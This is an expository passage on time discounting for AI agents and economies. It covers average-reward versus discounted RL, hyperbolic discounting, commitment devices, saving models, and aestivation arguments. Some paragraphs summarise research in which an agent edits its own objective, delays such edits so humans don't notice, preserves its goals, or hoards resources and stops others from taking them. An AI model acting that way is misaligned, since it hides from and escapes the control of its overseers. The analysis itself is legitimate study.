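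In 1965, the economist Peter Diamond published a more formal objection, which concerns any objective that gives each infinite stream of well-being a single numerical score. Suppose the score changes only slightly when the stream changes slightly, and rises whenever one generation becomes better off and none becomes worse off. Diamond proved that such a score cannot give all generations equal weight. Average reward treats dates equally but fails the second condition, because making one generation better off does not change the average. For the same reason, an agent can idle for any finite time without lowering its average reward. The overtaking criterion satisfies the second condition by ranking pairs of streams without scoring each one, but it leaves some pairs unranked.

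Ramsey may not have consistently rejected discounting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) discusses a private talk he gave before the 1928 paper, in which he discounted the future. One explanation it gives, from the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, is that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the paper concerned the rate a society should use.

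Ramsey's moral argument applies to an artificial agent if its reward measures the well-being of people living at different times. The argument is much weaker if the reward counts parcels delivered, because a customer who wants parcels sooner does not treat anyone unfairly by preferring an agent that discounts.

### Average reward or γ near 1?

Reinforcement learning researchers call a task "continuing" if it has no natural end, such as controlling a power grid. They disagree about whether agents should learn such tasks by maximising average reward directly or by using a discounted objective with γ close to 1.

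*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) notes that most leading algorithms optimise a discounted score, although researchers usually judge them by total or average reward. It calls discounting a "crutch" for the long-term average that researchers actually want. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) also evaluates agents by average reward but trains them with discounted algorithms, because researchers understand those better. It justifies this choice with the result that, when the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, every policy optimal for the discounted objective also maximises average reward.

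*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) argues that discounting is often a poor fit for continuing tasks, partly because learning becomes slow and potentially unstable as γ approaches 1. In a standard method for calculating values, each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Reducing the error to 1% of its original size therefore takes up to about 460 rounds at γ = 0.99 and 46,000 at γ = 0.9999.

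Another reason is that the best policy under discounting can depend on where the agent starts. This happens when the agent cannot represent every policy, as is usual when a neural network has to generalise across many situations. Suppose a machine alternates between two states, X and Y, which look identical to the agent, so it must always pull the same lever. The left lever gives a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y, and the right lever gives 0 in X and 0.95 in Y. With γ = 0.9, the left lever is better if the machine starts in X and the right lever is better if it starts in Y. The left lever has the higher average reward per step, 0.5 against 0.475, wherever the machine starts.

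Designers could try to remove this dependence by weighting each starting state by how often the policy visits it in the long run, but γ would then have no effect on which policy is best. The expected reward at every step would equal the policy's average reward, ρ, so the discounted score would be ρ + γρ + γ²ρ + …, or ρ/(1 − γ). This ranks policies exactly as average reward does.

Raising γ above 0.95 also solves the problem in this example, because the left lever is then better from both starting states. If the right lever gave a reward of 0.999 instead, γ would have to be above 0.999. This fits the observation in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that high discount factors work particularly well when the best action is much better than the alternatives.

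The case for average reward seems stronger for judging continuing tasks than for abandoning discounted training. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* acknowledges that few deep learning algorithms for average reward exist, so designers who choose average reward have fewer tested methods. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* combines discounted algorithms with reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward from each reward. If the average is 1 and γ = 0.999, this removes a constant of 1,000 from every state's value, which would not help the agent choose between actions. As γ approaches 1, the remaining values approach the bias, so they still reflect temporary losses that average reward ignores.

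Those losses can matter in practice because even a continuing task eventually stops. If someone switches the idling agent off after two million steps, it will have produced half as much as an agent that worked from the start.

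## Hyperbolic discounting and plans that change

A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward k steps away a weight of 1/(1 + ck), which falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. With c = 0.1, a reward loses about 9% of its weight if it moves from this step to the next, but only 0.9% if it moves from 100 steps away to 101.

The formula became popular because it fits behaviour. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons all discounted in roughly this way.

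In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), the economist David Laibson uses a simpler version that keeps the steep early fall. He calls it quasi-hyperbolic and writes the weights as 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. His δ multiplies the weight at each step, so it corresponds to γ here, not to the discount rate. In his illustration, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, so the first four weights are 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582. Any delay removes 40% of the weight, and each step removes a further 1% of what remains.

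### Preference reversal

Suppose an agent with c = 0.1 can have 10 units now or 15 units ten steps from now. The 15 units have a weight of 1/2, so they count for 7.5 and the agent takes the 10. If both delays are 30 steps longer, the 10 units count for 10/4, or 2.5, and the 15 units count for 15/5, or 3, so the agent prefers the 15. If it is free to reconsider, it will abandon the plan to wait for the 15 once the smaller reward is fewer than ten steps away, although the rewards are the same and it has learned nothing new.

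Delaying two rewards by the same amount never changes which one an exponential discounter prefers. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 10, or a reward of 15 that arrives 10 steps later. Adding 30 steps to both delays multiplies both scores by γ³⁰, so with or without the added delay, the agent prefers the 15 if γ is above about 0.960 and the 10 if γ is lower. Many people do change their preference. *Time Consistent Discounting* gives the example of people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

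A trader can exploit these reversals. Suppose the agent owns a claim to 10 units at step 30. At step 0, it would pay up to 0.5 units to swap this for a claim to 15 units at step 40. At step 30, it would pay up to 2.5 units to swap back. After both trades, it has its original claim but has lost both payments. An agent that foresaw the second trade would refuse the first. A set of trades that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* lists vulnerability to Dutch books among the problems that changing preferences cause.

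Access to credit can hide the reversals. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) note in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount payments exponentially at that rate. At 3% interest per step, 10 units grow to 13.4 in ten steps, so the agent should always choose the later 15 and borrow against it if it wants to spend sooner. At 5%, 10 units grow to 16.3, so it should always choose the earlier 10. An observer who studied only these choices would learn the interest rate but nothing about the agent's own discount weights.

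### Two opposite effects on investment

Hyperbolic weights sum to infinity, so over an infinite horizon any permanent gain outweighs any finite loss, as it does under the overtaking criterion.

However, the sum grows very slowly. With c = 0.1, the workshop tool breaks even by step 72. If it raised output by only 1% instead of 50%, it would need about 3 × 10³² steps to break even, so an agent with any realistic deadline should refuse it. Without discounting, the same tool would need about 1,010 steps.

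Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising 1 + ck to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum of the discount weights finite. A small enough permanent gain then no longer outweighs a large loss.

The steep early fall in the weights has the opposite effect, because it gives the agent a reason to put costs off. Suppose a quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.6 and a per-step factor of 0.99 can pay 10 units once to gain 1 unit at every later step:

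- Starting now scores −10 + 0.6 × 99 = 49.4.
- Starting at the next step scores −5.9 + 58.8 = 52.9.
- Starting one step after that scores 52.3.

The agent plans to start at the next step. But when that step arrives, the loss from starting has full weight again and the agent faces the same three scores. If it doesn't foresee this, it postpones the investment forever and scores 0.

The pattern follows from the break-even discount factor, which is 10/11, or about 0.909, for paying 10 units to get 1 more per step. The agent weights the next step 0.594 times as much as this one, which is below break-even, so it prefers to wait. It weights each later step 0.99 times as much as the one before, which is above break-even, so it plans to wait only one step. An exponential discounter applies the same factor at every step, so if the terms of the investment never change, it should start at once or not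 at all.

A hyperbolic agent can show both effects at once. The machine that costs 20 units and adds 1 unit per step breaks even at a discount factor of 20/21. With c = 0.1, the agent's weight on the eleventh step ahead is 20/21 of its weight on the tenth, so its best plan is to buy the machine in ten steps. Ten steps later, its best plan is again to wait ten steps, so it never buys the machine, even though it values buying it above never buying it by an unlimited amount.

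In the workshop, a quasi-hyperbolic agent with Laibson's numbers scores 81.4 if it starts the tool at once, 81.6 if it starts at the next step and 60.4 if it never starts. At each step it delays again to gain 0.2, so it never starts and loses 21 units. Even if someone else completed nine of the ten stages, it would put off the last one, because finishing now instead of at the next step would lose 1 unit immediately and gain 1.5 units one step later, which it values now at only 0.89.

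An observer could easily mistake this agent for a very impatient one, because an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 also never builds the tool. Never building is the best policy under the exponential discounter's weights, but under the quasi-hyperbolic agent's weights, starting immediately scores higher at every step than never starting.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

A naive agent expects to carry out its present plan, while a sophisticated one correctly predicts how it will choose later. The sophisticated agent rejects any plan it would later abandon and picks the best of the rest. Strotz called this "consistent planning".

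Researchers usually model this as a game in which the agent at each step is a separate player with its own weights. A solution is an equilibrium, in which no player would do better by changing only its own choice.

For the investment that costs 10 units and pays 1 per step, starting now scores 49.4, while expecting to start n steps from now scores 53.4 × 0.99ⁿ. Waiting therefore scores higher when n is between 1 and 7, but lower when n is 8. In one equilibrium, a sophisticated agent would start at steps 0, 8, 16 and so on if it had not already done so, and would wait at every other step, so it starts immediately. In another, it would start at steps 7, 15, 23 and so on, so it waits seven steps. A sophisticated agent following a pattern like these never waits more than seven steps, whereas the naive agent waits forever.

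The agent's objective doesn't determine which of these patterns it should follow. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions, but it may not be the only one. A sophisticated version of their agent with the two-step moving horizon and the growing reward has two equilibria. The agent collects 1/2 at once in one and 2/3 a step later in the other. They consider this another reason to give agents time-consistent weights.

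They also show that small inconsistencies do little harm. The total change in the agent's discount weights from step to step limits its loss, as measured by its initial weights, so rounding errors in an exponential discount function cannot cause endless postponement.

Whether an agent is naive affects what we can infer about its preferences from its choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes Alice, a naive hyperbolic discounter who does not predict that she will want to stop at a donut shop once she is close to it. Her preferences alone cannot explain her route, because it is poor whether she prefers the donut shop or the vegetarian cafe. A sophisticated discounter would foresee the temptation and could take a route that avoids it.

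### Agents that bind themselves

An agent that expects to abandon its plan may be able to prevent this by removing its later options or attaching a penalty to them. Suppose the quasi-hyperbolic agent must either start its investment now, for a score of 49.4, or bind itself to start at the next step, for a score of 52.9 minus whatever it gives up to do so. It should be willing to give up as much as about 3.5 units.

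| Agent | When it starts the investment | Score under its weights at step 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Never | 0 |
| Sophisticated, unable to bind itself | Within seven steps | 49.4 to 52.9 |
| Able to bind itself at no cost | At the next step | 52.9 |

People also give up money for such constraints. Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the earlier payments. Laibson argues that assets that are hard to sell, such as houses and pensions, serve the same purpose. In his model, a consumer has to start selling this kind of asset one period before receiving the money, so she cannot spend it on impulse. He calculates that over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 were illiquid. People also hold illiquid assets for other reasons, so the figure is an upper limit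 on how much wealth they use to constrain themselves. His model also implies that financial innovations can leave people worse off by making their savings easier to access.

Self-binding, in which an agent gives up some reward to limit its own later options, looks wasteful to an observer who assumes exponential discounting. An exponential discounter in a predictable world would lose that reward for nothing, because it would have carried out its plan anyway.

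Binding itself to a plan is riskier for an agent that is uncertain about the future. Strotz thought this risk was the main reason people don't bind themselves more often, since they also pay to keep their options open.

### Fixing the weights

An agent that can edit its own objective has another way to stick to its plans. Miller and Yampolskiy consider an agent that weights a reward t periods away by 1/(1 + t). They propose that it could change this weight to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of periods since the change. Every future date then keeps the weight it had when the agent made the change.

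Fixing the agent's weights at step 0 also works with c = 0.1. At step 30, the agent still gives an immediate reward a weight of 1/4 and a reward ten steps away a weight of 1/5. The 15 units count for 3 and the 10 units for 2.5, so the agent waits for the 15 as planned.

An agent that discounts hyperbolically has reason to edit its objective so that the relative weights of future dates stay fixed, because it evaluates the edit using its present weights. Without the edit, its later choices will sometimes score worse on those weights than the plan it now prefers. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced agents would usually try to preserve their objectives, because an agent with a different objective would do less to achieve the present one. The same reasoning favours an edit here, since the weights would otherwise shift with time.

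Fixing the weights also makes the agent more patient as it ages. With c = 0.1, an agent that fixes its weights at step 0 is ready to buy the machine or build the workshop tool after about ten steps, and to run the five-step test of an unfamiliar technique after about 240. A naive agent that did not fix its weights would postpone all three forever. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* also recommends a time-consistent discount function whose effective horizon grows with time.

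The result depends on when the agent makes the change. The agent that must choose between 10 units at step 30 and 15 at step 40 locks in a preference for the 10 if it fixes its weights at step 25. Strotz compared a person over time to "an infinity of individuals" and doubted that any one of them had the right to decide for the rest. He suggested letting people bind themselves only if the commitment starts a couple of years later, so that no immediate pleasure is at stake when they commit.

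Miller and Yampolskiy also give reasons why an agent might not change its weights. Its designers may have blocked such edits, or the agent may be able to constrain its later choices in other ways, even by reducing its own future intelligence or resources. It might also delay the edits so that humans don't discover that it can modify itself.

Their argument is informal, and they do not test it on any system. They also claim that an objective that emerged unpredictably from an agent's code would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most discount functions are. That claim is weaker, because a development process could still be unlikely to produce an inconsistent function even if most functions are inconsistent.

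### Hyperbolic weights from an uncertain hazard

A constant, known chance of being stopped leads to exponential discounting. Sozou's *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998) showed that uncertainty about that chance can explain why people's choices depart from this pattern.

Suppose an agent does not discount, but a hazard may end its activity. If the hazard rate is λ, the agent survives k steps with probability e^(−λk). The agent knows that λ is constant, but not what it is. Suppose it considers low values likelier than high ones, with a probability density of (1/c)e^(−λ/c), which has an average of c. To find its overall chance of surviving k steps, it averages over all possible values of λ:

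∫ (1/c) e^(−λ/c) e^(−λk) dλ = (1/c) / (1/c + k) = 1/(1 + ck)

Integrating from zero to infinity gives the hyperbolic weight. Other beliefs about the hazard give other discount functions. For example, if the agent thinks every rate between 0 and c is equally likely, the weight is (1 − e^(−ck))/(ck).

This explains how an agent can, at the same moment, rank two nearby rewards one way and two distant rewards the other way, but it does not justify changing plans later. Each step the agent survives is evidence that the hazard is low. With c = 0.1, its average estimate of the hazard falls from 0.1 to 0.025 after 30 steps. A reward of 15 units ten steps away is then worth 15/1.25, or 12, so the agent still prefers it to 10 units now. It gives future dates the same relative weights as the agent that fixed its weights at step 0. The reversal appears only if the agent does not learn from its survival,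 for example because its designers built a fixed value of c into its objective.

Other kinds of uncertainty may better explain reversals. Fedus and colleagues cite the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, who derived both hyperbolic discounting and preference reversals from uncertainty about when a reward will arrive.

### Why the lowest rate dominates

Weitzman (1998) makes a related argument in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, which is about public projects with very long-term effects, such as measures against climate change. The uncertainty in his argument is about the future return on capital rather than survival.

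Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1%, 4% or 7% a year. A benefit of 1,000 units in 200 years is worth about 135 today at 1%, 0.3 at 4% and almost nothing at 7%. The average is about 45, nearly all of it from the 1% case. A single rate of about 1.5% would give the same value, while the average rate of 4% would give only 0.3. Over 20 years, the three cases differ much less, and the equivalent single rate is about 3.4%. As the delay grows, the equivalent rate falls towards 1%.

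The hyperbolic case has no lowest positive rate, because the agent gives some probability to hazards arbitrarily close to zero. With c = 0.1, the agent thinks there is only about a 1% chance that the hazard is below 0.001. But those low hazards account for about 64% of the weight it gives to a reward 1,000 steps away, because it probably wouldn't survive that long if the hazard were higher.

These very low hazards are also why hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum. If the agent were certain that the hazard was at least 0.001, the sum could not exceed about 1,000, and a small enough permanent gain would not justify a large sacrifice. A hyperbolic agent is therefore willing to make huge sacrifices for tiny permanent gains only because of possibilities it considers very unlikely.

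*Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* reaches a similar conclusion about climate change. In its model, even a tiny probability that the rate of time preference is close to zero can make expected discounted damage grow without limit.

Averaging several objectives can produce preference reversals even without uncertainty. Suppose designers compromise between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 by having an agent score each option under both and average the results. The agent prefers 10 units now to 15 units ten steps later, which score 9.4. When both options are 30 steps further away, it prefers the 15 units, which score 5.1 against 3.9 for the 10 units. Each objective is time-consistent on its own, but the average is not if the agent resets the two objectives to equal weight at every step. The designers could avoid this by fixing the combined weight of every date at the start.

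### Agents that learn with hyperbolic weights

Most reinforcement learning algorithms depend on exponential discounting. They estimate the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next situation. With hyperbolic weights, no single multiplier works, because the weights fall by a different proportion at each step.

Fedus and colleagues avoid this problem by treating hyperbolic weights as an average of exponential ones. Their agent simultaneously learns a separate value estimate for each of many discount factors, then combines the estimates so that the overall discount approximates 1/(1 + ck). The method is exact if the agent uses infinitely many discount factors and all the estimates are for the same policy.

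They first tested it in Pathworld, where the agent makes one choice among several paths. Path i takes i² steps and ends with a reward of i, so longer paths offer more reward but expose the agent to more risk. The agent trained with hyperbolic weights and no hazard. The researchers then removed the discounting and drew an unknown hazard for each run, with an average of 0.05.

When the agent's c matched the real average hazard, its estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best agent with a single γ. An exponential agent with γ = 0.975 still chose the best path, though it estimated the paths' values poorly.

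The advantage was less reliable when the agent's beliefs about the hazard were wrong. Doubling c raised the hyperbolic agent's error to 0.493, and halving it raised the error to 0.814, which is worse than that of the exponential agent with the best single γ. When the researchers drew the hazard from a uniform distribution instead, the errors were 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for the exponential agent with γ = 0.975. Pathworld cannot show whether hyperbolic agents abandon their plans, because the agents choose only once.

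The researchers then added their method to Rainbow, a strong learning algorithm, and tested it on 19 randomly chosen Atari games with three runs per game. The combination improved on Rainbow alone in 14 of them. To find out why, they built another agent that learned the same set of value estimates but chose its actions using a single γ. It performed nearly as well, so acting on hyperbolic preferences added little. The improvement seems to come from learning about several horizons at once, which probably helps the agent form a better internal representation of the game.

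This is unsurprising, because Atari games lack the uncertain hazard that hyperbolic discounting is suited to. Fedus and colleagues expect hyperbolic discounting to help most where the hazard is unknown and the agent must choose between small early rewards and large late ones. They also acknowledge that real hazards can change over time and can depend on what the agent does, which a fixed hyperbolic discount function would not account for.

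*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* keeps the idea of learning several horizons but drops the hyperbolic weights. Its agent learns how much to rely on each discount factor in each situation. The researchers trained it on three small grid tasks in turn. When they tested each discount factor alone, the best effective horizons were 16 to 32 steps for collecting scattered rewards and 128 steps for a task with a large reward that disappears after a time limit.

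The adaptive agent scored between 36 and 40 points per episode across its ten runs, comparable to the best single discount factors. On the third task, it always learned to collect the large reward but collected the smaller ones less consistently, and in five runs it relied mostly on poorly suited discount factors. The study does not compare it with other methods that adjust γ automatically.

The agent learned its mixture by trying to predict the undiscounted total reward, so a change in the mixture between tasks did not mean that its objective had changed.

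## The argument that patient agents accumulate for the far future

An agent with γ = 0.999 should buy the machine, build the workshop tool and test the unfamiliar technique. Some writers reach a much larger conclusion about patient agents: that a capable one would keep acquiring resources for as long as it could, and would save most of them for the far future. The argument has four steps:

1. More resources help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised this claim in a 2014 book about superintelligent machines.
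2. Resources can produce more resources, so an agent that saves now will have more to use later.
3. An agent with γ near 1 gives later rewards almost as much weight as present ones.
4. It should therefore spend little now, acquire as much as it can, and stop anyone from taking what it has.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps only if resources also grow faster than the agent's discount weights fall and extra spending keeps adding to its reward. A simple saving model includes both conditions.

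### Spending and saving

Suppose an agent starts with 100 units of wealth. At each step it spends part of its wealth to get a reward, and the rest grows by a factor of R before the next step. Let the reward be the natural logarithm of the amount spent, so that raising spending from 1 unit to 2 adds as much reward as raising it from 100 to 200.

Under the best plan, the agent can't gain by moving a little spending from one step to the next. Suppose it spends c now and c′ at the next step. Cutting present spending by a tiny amount ε lowers its present reward by ε/c. The saved amount grows to Rε and adds Rε/c′ to the next step's reward, which is worth γRε/c′ now. The gain equals the loss when c′ = γRc, so spending changes by a factor of γR per step. If the agent always spends the same share s of its wealth, its wealth and spending both change by a factor of R(1 − s) per step, which equals γR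 only if s = 1 − γ.

An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore spends 10% of its wealth at each step, and an agent with γ = 0.99 spends 1%. At R = 1.05, the first agent's wealth shrinks by 5.5% per step and falls to about 0.35 units after 100 steps. The second agent's wealth grows by 3.95% per step and reaches about 4,800 units, 48 times the starting amount.

The patient agent still spends something at every step. It spends 1 unit at the first step, while the impatient agent spends 10, but from step 25 onwards the patient agent spends more. An observer who watched only the first 20 steps would see an agent that hoarded most of its wealth and got little reward from it.

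Wealth grows only if γ is above 1/R, which is about 0.952 here. The machine that costs 20 units and adds 1 unit per step breaks even at the same γ, because it also returns 5% per step. Even a patient agent runs down its wealth if returns are too low. If R falls to 1.005, the agent with γ = 0.99 has only about 60 units left after 100 steps.

Suppose reward equals the amount spent. A unit saved for one step grows to R units, which the agent discounts to γR. If γR is below 1, the agent should spend everything immediately. If γR is above 1, it should keep postponing, so it has no best date to spend, like someone deciding when to drink a wine that improves forever.

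Most goals probably lie between those that can always use more resources and those that need very few. Let η measure how fast the value of another unit falls as spending rises, so that η = 0 for linear reward and η = 1 for logarithmic reward. The best plan multiplies spending by (γR)^(1/η) at each step. The table shows the result for γ = 0.99 and R = 1.05.

| Reward from spending c | η | Share of wealth spent per step | Wealth after 100 steps |
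|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | No best plan: saving longer is always better | – |
| √c | 0.5 | No best plan: saving longer is always better | – |
| ln c | 1 | 1.0% | 4,800 |
| −1/c | 2 | 2.9% | 690 |
| −1/c³ | 4 | 3.8% | 260 |

All of these agents are equally patient and face the same returns. An agent for which extra spending quickly loses value accumulates much less, because it would rather spend more now than be far richer later. Whether wealth grows or shrinks depends only on whether γR is above 1, not on η.

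### The Ramsey rule

Taking logarithms of the growth factor gives a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

g = (r − δ)/η

Here g is the growth rate of spending, r = ln R is the rate of return, and δ = −ln γ is the discount rate. At R = 1.05 and γ = 0.99, r is about 4.9% and δ about 1.0%, so spending grows by about 3.9% per step with logarithmic reward and by about 1.9% if η = 2.

The formula follows from the second half of the 1928 paper in which Ramsey rejected discounting. He found that if a community discounts anyway, the value of an extra unit of consumption should fall at a rate of r − δ, the interest rate minus the discount rate. If the discount rate is higher than the interest rate, that value rises instead, and the community consumes less and less until it reaches bare subsistence, having used up its capital and borrowed as much as lenders allow.

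*Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) gives a modern version in continuous time. With logarithmic reward, the agent spends its budget at a proportional rate of δ, whatever the rate of return. The agent has no best plan if δ is at or below r(1 − η), which is why the square-root agent in the table postpones spending. At a 5% return, that agent has a best plan only if its γ is below about 0.976.

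The Ramsey rule corrects the third step of the argument. A discount rate of 1% is low compared with a return of 5% and high compared with a return of 0.1%, so whether an agent is patient enough to accumulate depends on the return it can earn. A long-lived agent will also face different returns at different times. It may accumulate while easy gains remain and spend more heavily once it has taken them.

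### The most patient end up with the most

Another version of the argument requires only some agents to be patient. Suppose two agents with logarithmic reward both earn 5% per step. One has γ = 0.99 and starts with 1% of their combined wealth, and the other has γ = 0.98 and starts with 99%. Both get richer, but the more patient agent's wealth grows about 1% faster at each step because it spends a smaller share of what it has. Without taking anything from the other agent, it overtakes it after 453 steps and owns 99.6% of their combined wealth after 1,000.

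Returns usually fall as capital accumulates, because agents take the best investments first, and this makes the outcome more lopsided. The patient agent keeps saving until R falls to 1/0.99 (about 1.0101). At that return its wealth stays level, but the other agent's wealth shrinks by about 1% per step.

Ramsey ended his paper with a case in which families live forever and discount at different rates, and the interest rate settles somewhere between those rates. Families who discount less than the interest rate, whom he called "the thrifty", save until they reach bliss, the maximum rate of enjoyment. The rest, "the improvident", fall to subsistence. The economist Takashi Hayashi describes the same split as an uneasy implication of the standard model. At a constant interest rate, some households' wealth shrinks to nothing or to subsistence, while the wealth of the rest grows without limit.

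The best-known later treatment is Becker's *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). Trammell summarises Becker and others as finding that, in the limit, the most patient members of a society can come to own all of its wealth simply because they consume less and invest more.

People's time preferences seem to vary enough for this to matter. Trammell reports a survey of donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Of the 377 who answered a question about time preference, 44% gave later benefits the same weight as earlier ones, and 10% discounted later benefits by at least 5% a year.

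Still, the result describes the long-run limit, and Ramsey warned that an economy might take centuries to get near it, if it ever did. The result can also fail when new agents keep arriving with no wealth. Bouché and Pakhnin study such an economy in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*. In one possible long-run outcome, the most patient agents own everything, but in another, less patient agents also hold capital.

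The selection argument also assumes that agents keep what they earn. An AI agent whose operator collects all of its output can't accumulate wealth, however patient it is. The argument would be much more relevant if many agents held and reinvested their own funds. Most of those funds could then end up with unusually patient agents, even if developers had made very few such agents.

### Patience that looks like withholding

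A patient agent may save even more when an impatient one shares its goal. Suppose two funders have 50 units each and support the same charity over two periods, with no interest. The benefit in each period is the logarithm of total spending in that period. The patient funder weights the periods equally, and the impatient funder gives the second period half weight.

Alone, the patient funder would spend 25 units in each period. But the impatient funder wants to spend twice as much in the first period as in the second, so it spends all 50 of its units in the first. The patient funder then does best to spend nothing in the first period and 50 in the second, which gives the equal split it wants. To someone who saw only the first period, the impatient funder would seem to be providing all the funding.

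Trammell shows that when funders differ in patience, the impatient one typically funds the earlier periods and the patient one the later periods. In the simplest settings, the patient funder spends nothing before some date and the impatient funder spends nothing after it. The impatient funder also benefits from moving first, because it can spend heavily early on and leave the patient one to pay for the later periods.

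Trammell applies the result to donor-advised funds, accounts in which people set money aside for charity and choose the recipients later. By his count, these held almost $150 billion in the United States. Critics say the delay unjustifiably withholds money from charity or is even a form of tax evasion, and in 2021 two senators proposed a law to speed up the payments. Trammell replies that patient donors may be responding rationally to other people's overspending. His model doesn't establish that most of these donors are patient, and the tax advantages would attract impatient donors too.

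Trammell finds that as an unusually patient funder's share of the total budget approaches zero, the funder would give up almost all of its own budget to avoid a minimum spending rate. If impatient funders have already paid for most of what is worth doing now, the money a patient funder is forced to spend now adds little, but it could have grown for a long time if left invested.

Saving has risks even for a donor who doesn't discount. The money may lose value, or later trustees may not share the donor's aims. *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) presents Trammell's view that the benefits of waiting can outweigh such risks, partly because later donors will know more about what works.

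### Waiting for a colder universe

The largest version of the argument concerns how an advanced civilisation, or a machine acting for one, would use the resources of whole galaxies. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that such a civilisation would expand early, gather matter and then lie dormant for about a trillion years. They call this aestivation, a term for sleeping through a hot season, and offer it as a possible reason why people have seen no sign of aliens.

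An agent has reason to wait because computing can take less energy in a colder universe. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Reversible computers can avoid most erasures, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors. The background temperature of space is now about 3 kelvin, and it will fall to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. The same amount of energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of the Earth, converted to energy at that point, would power more computation than the whole observable universe could today.

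The temperature stops falling after that, so the civilisation has a reason to stop waiting. The authors note that this avoids the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", in which it is always better to wait a little longer.

They argue that advanced civilisations would probably discount little, because they would have reduced the risks to their survival and because steep discounters would never undertake projects as long as interstellar travel. But a 10³⁰-fold gain spread over 1.4 trillion years is a return of only about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. If value is proportional to computation, waiting is worthwhile only for an agent with a discount rate below that, or an effective horizon of at least 20 billion years, which is longer than the age of the universe. An agent that discounted by 1% every million years would be extremely patient by human standards but would still use its resources now.

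Sandberg and colleagues answer that a civilisation running on computers could switch itself off while it waits. If it discounts by the time it experiences, it applies no discount for the trillion years it spends switched off. Whether an agent discounts by calendar time or by its own running time therefore matters more here than its discount rate.

A civilisation that pauses can still lose its stored resources. If the chance of their being destroyed is the same each year, that annual chance must also be below about 5 in 100 billion for waiting to be worthwhile. The proposal assumes that a civilisation can hold its territory against rivals and coordinate well enough to stop its members from using the resources early.

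The argument also depends on how the agent values computation. With logarithmic reward, the best plan is to use a constant share of resources each year, whatever the return. An agent that discounted very little would then use its resources very slowly, but it wouldn't lie dormant first.

### The case for using resources now

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the physics of the aestivation argument. Erasing a random bit moves its disorder somewhere else. The argument assumes the disorder has to go into the background radiation, which takes less energy when the radiation is colder. But today's universe is full of matter that isn't in equilibrium, such as hot bodies near cold ones. Heat flowing from the hot body to the cold one can power the erasure, and the cold body absorbs the disorder. The number of bits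 the pair can erase depends on how far it is from equilibrium, not on the background temperature, so a civilisation that used the pair now would get as many erasures as one that waited.

Waiting does help once all the matter within reach has settled to a single temperature. The only remaining source of useful work is the temperature difference between that matter and the colder background. Under their formula, matter 10 times as hot as the background can power 6.7 units of erasure. If the background cools by a further factor of 100 before the civilisation uses the matter, the same matter can power 992 units, about 148 times as many. A civilisation that exploited the difference continuously as it widened would get almost nothing beyond the first 6.7.

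Even then, the civilisation could use spare matter to build insulated containers, trap some background radiation in them, and store the disorder there. It could reverse the process later, so it wouldn't lose any future gain. Bennett and colleagues conclude that until a civilisation has taken control of all accessible matter and fully exploited it, it has no reason to wait. Because even inert matter becomes useful for this purpose, the cooling of the universe gives the civilisation "an *additional* incentive" to control as much as possible.

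If Bennett and colleagues are correct, their criticism removes the prediction that patient agents will save resources but strengthens the prediction that they will acquire them. The two are easy to confuse because in the simple saving model an agent can have more later only by spending less now. In the world that Bennett and colleagues describe, a patient agent would expand and work at the same time. They caution that both sides rely on a simplified model of the background radiation, and that a more realistic one might overturn both arguments.

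### Expansion cannot stay exponential

A 5% annual return would multiply wealth by about 10²¹ in a thousand years. Better technology might sustain such growth for a while, but an agent that already uses nearby resources efficiently can grow only by reaching more distant ones. Because it can't travel faster than light, the region it can reach is at most a sphere with a radius proportional to time. If matter is spread evenly, the agent's resources grow no faster than the cube of time.

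Growth of this kind slows down in percentage terms. At time t, resources that follow t³ grow at a rate of 3/t, so the return is 3% a year after 100 years and 0.3% after 1,000. Exponential weights keep falling at the same rate, δ. The discounted value of the resources is proportional to

t³ e^(−δt)

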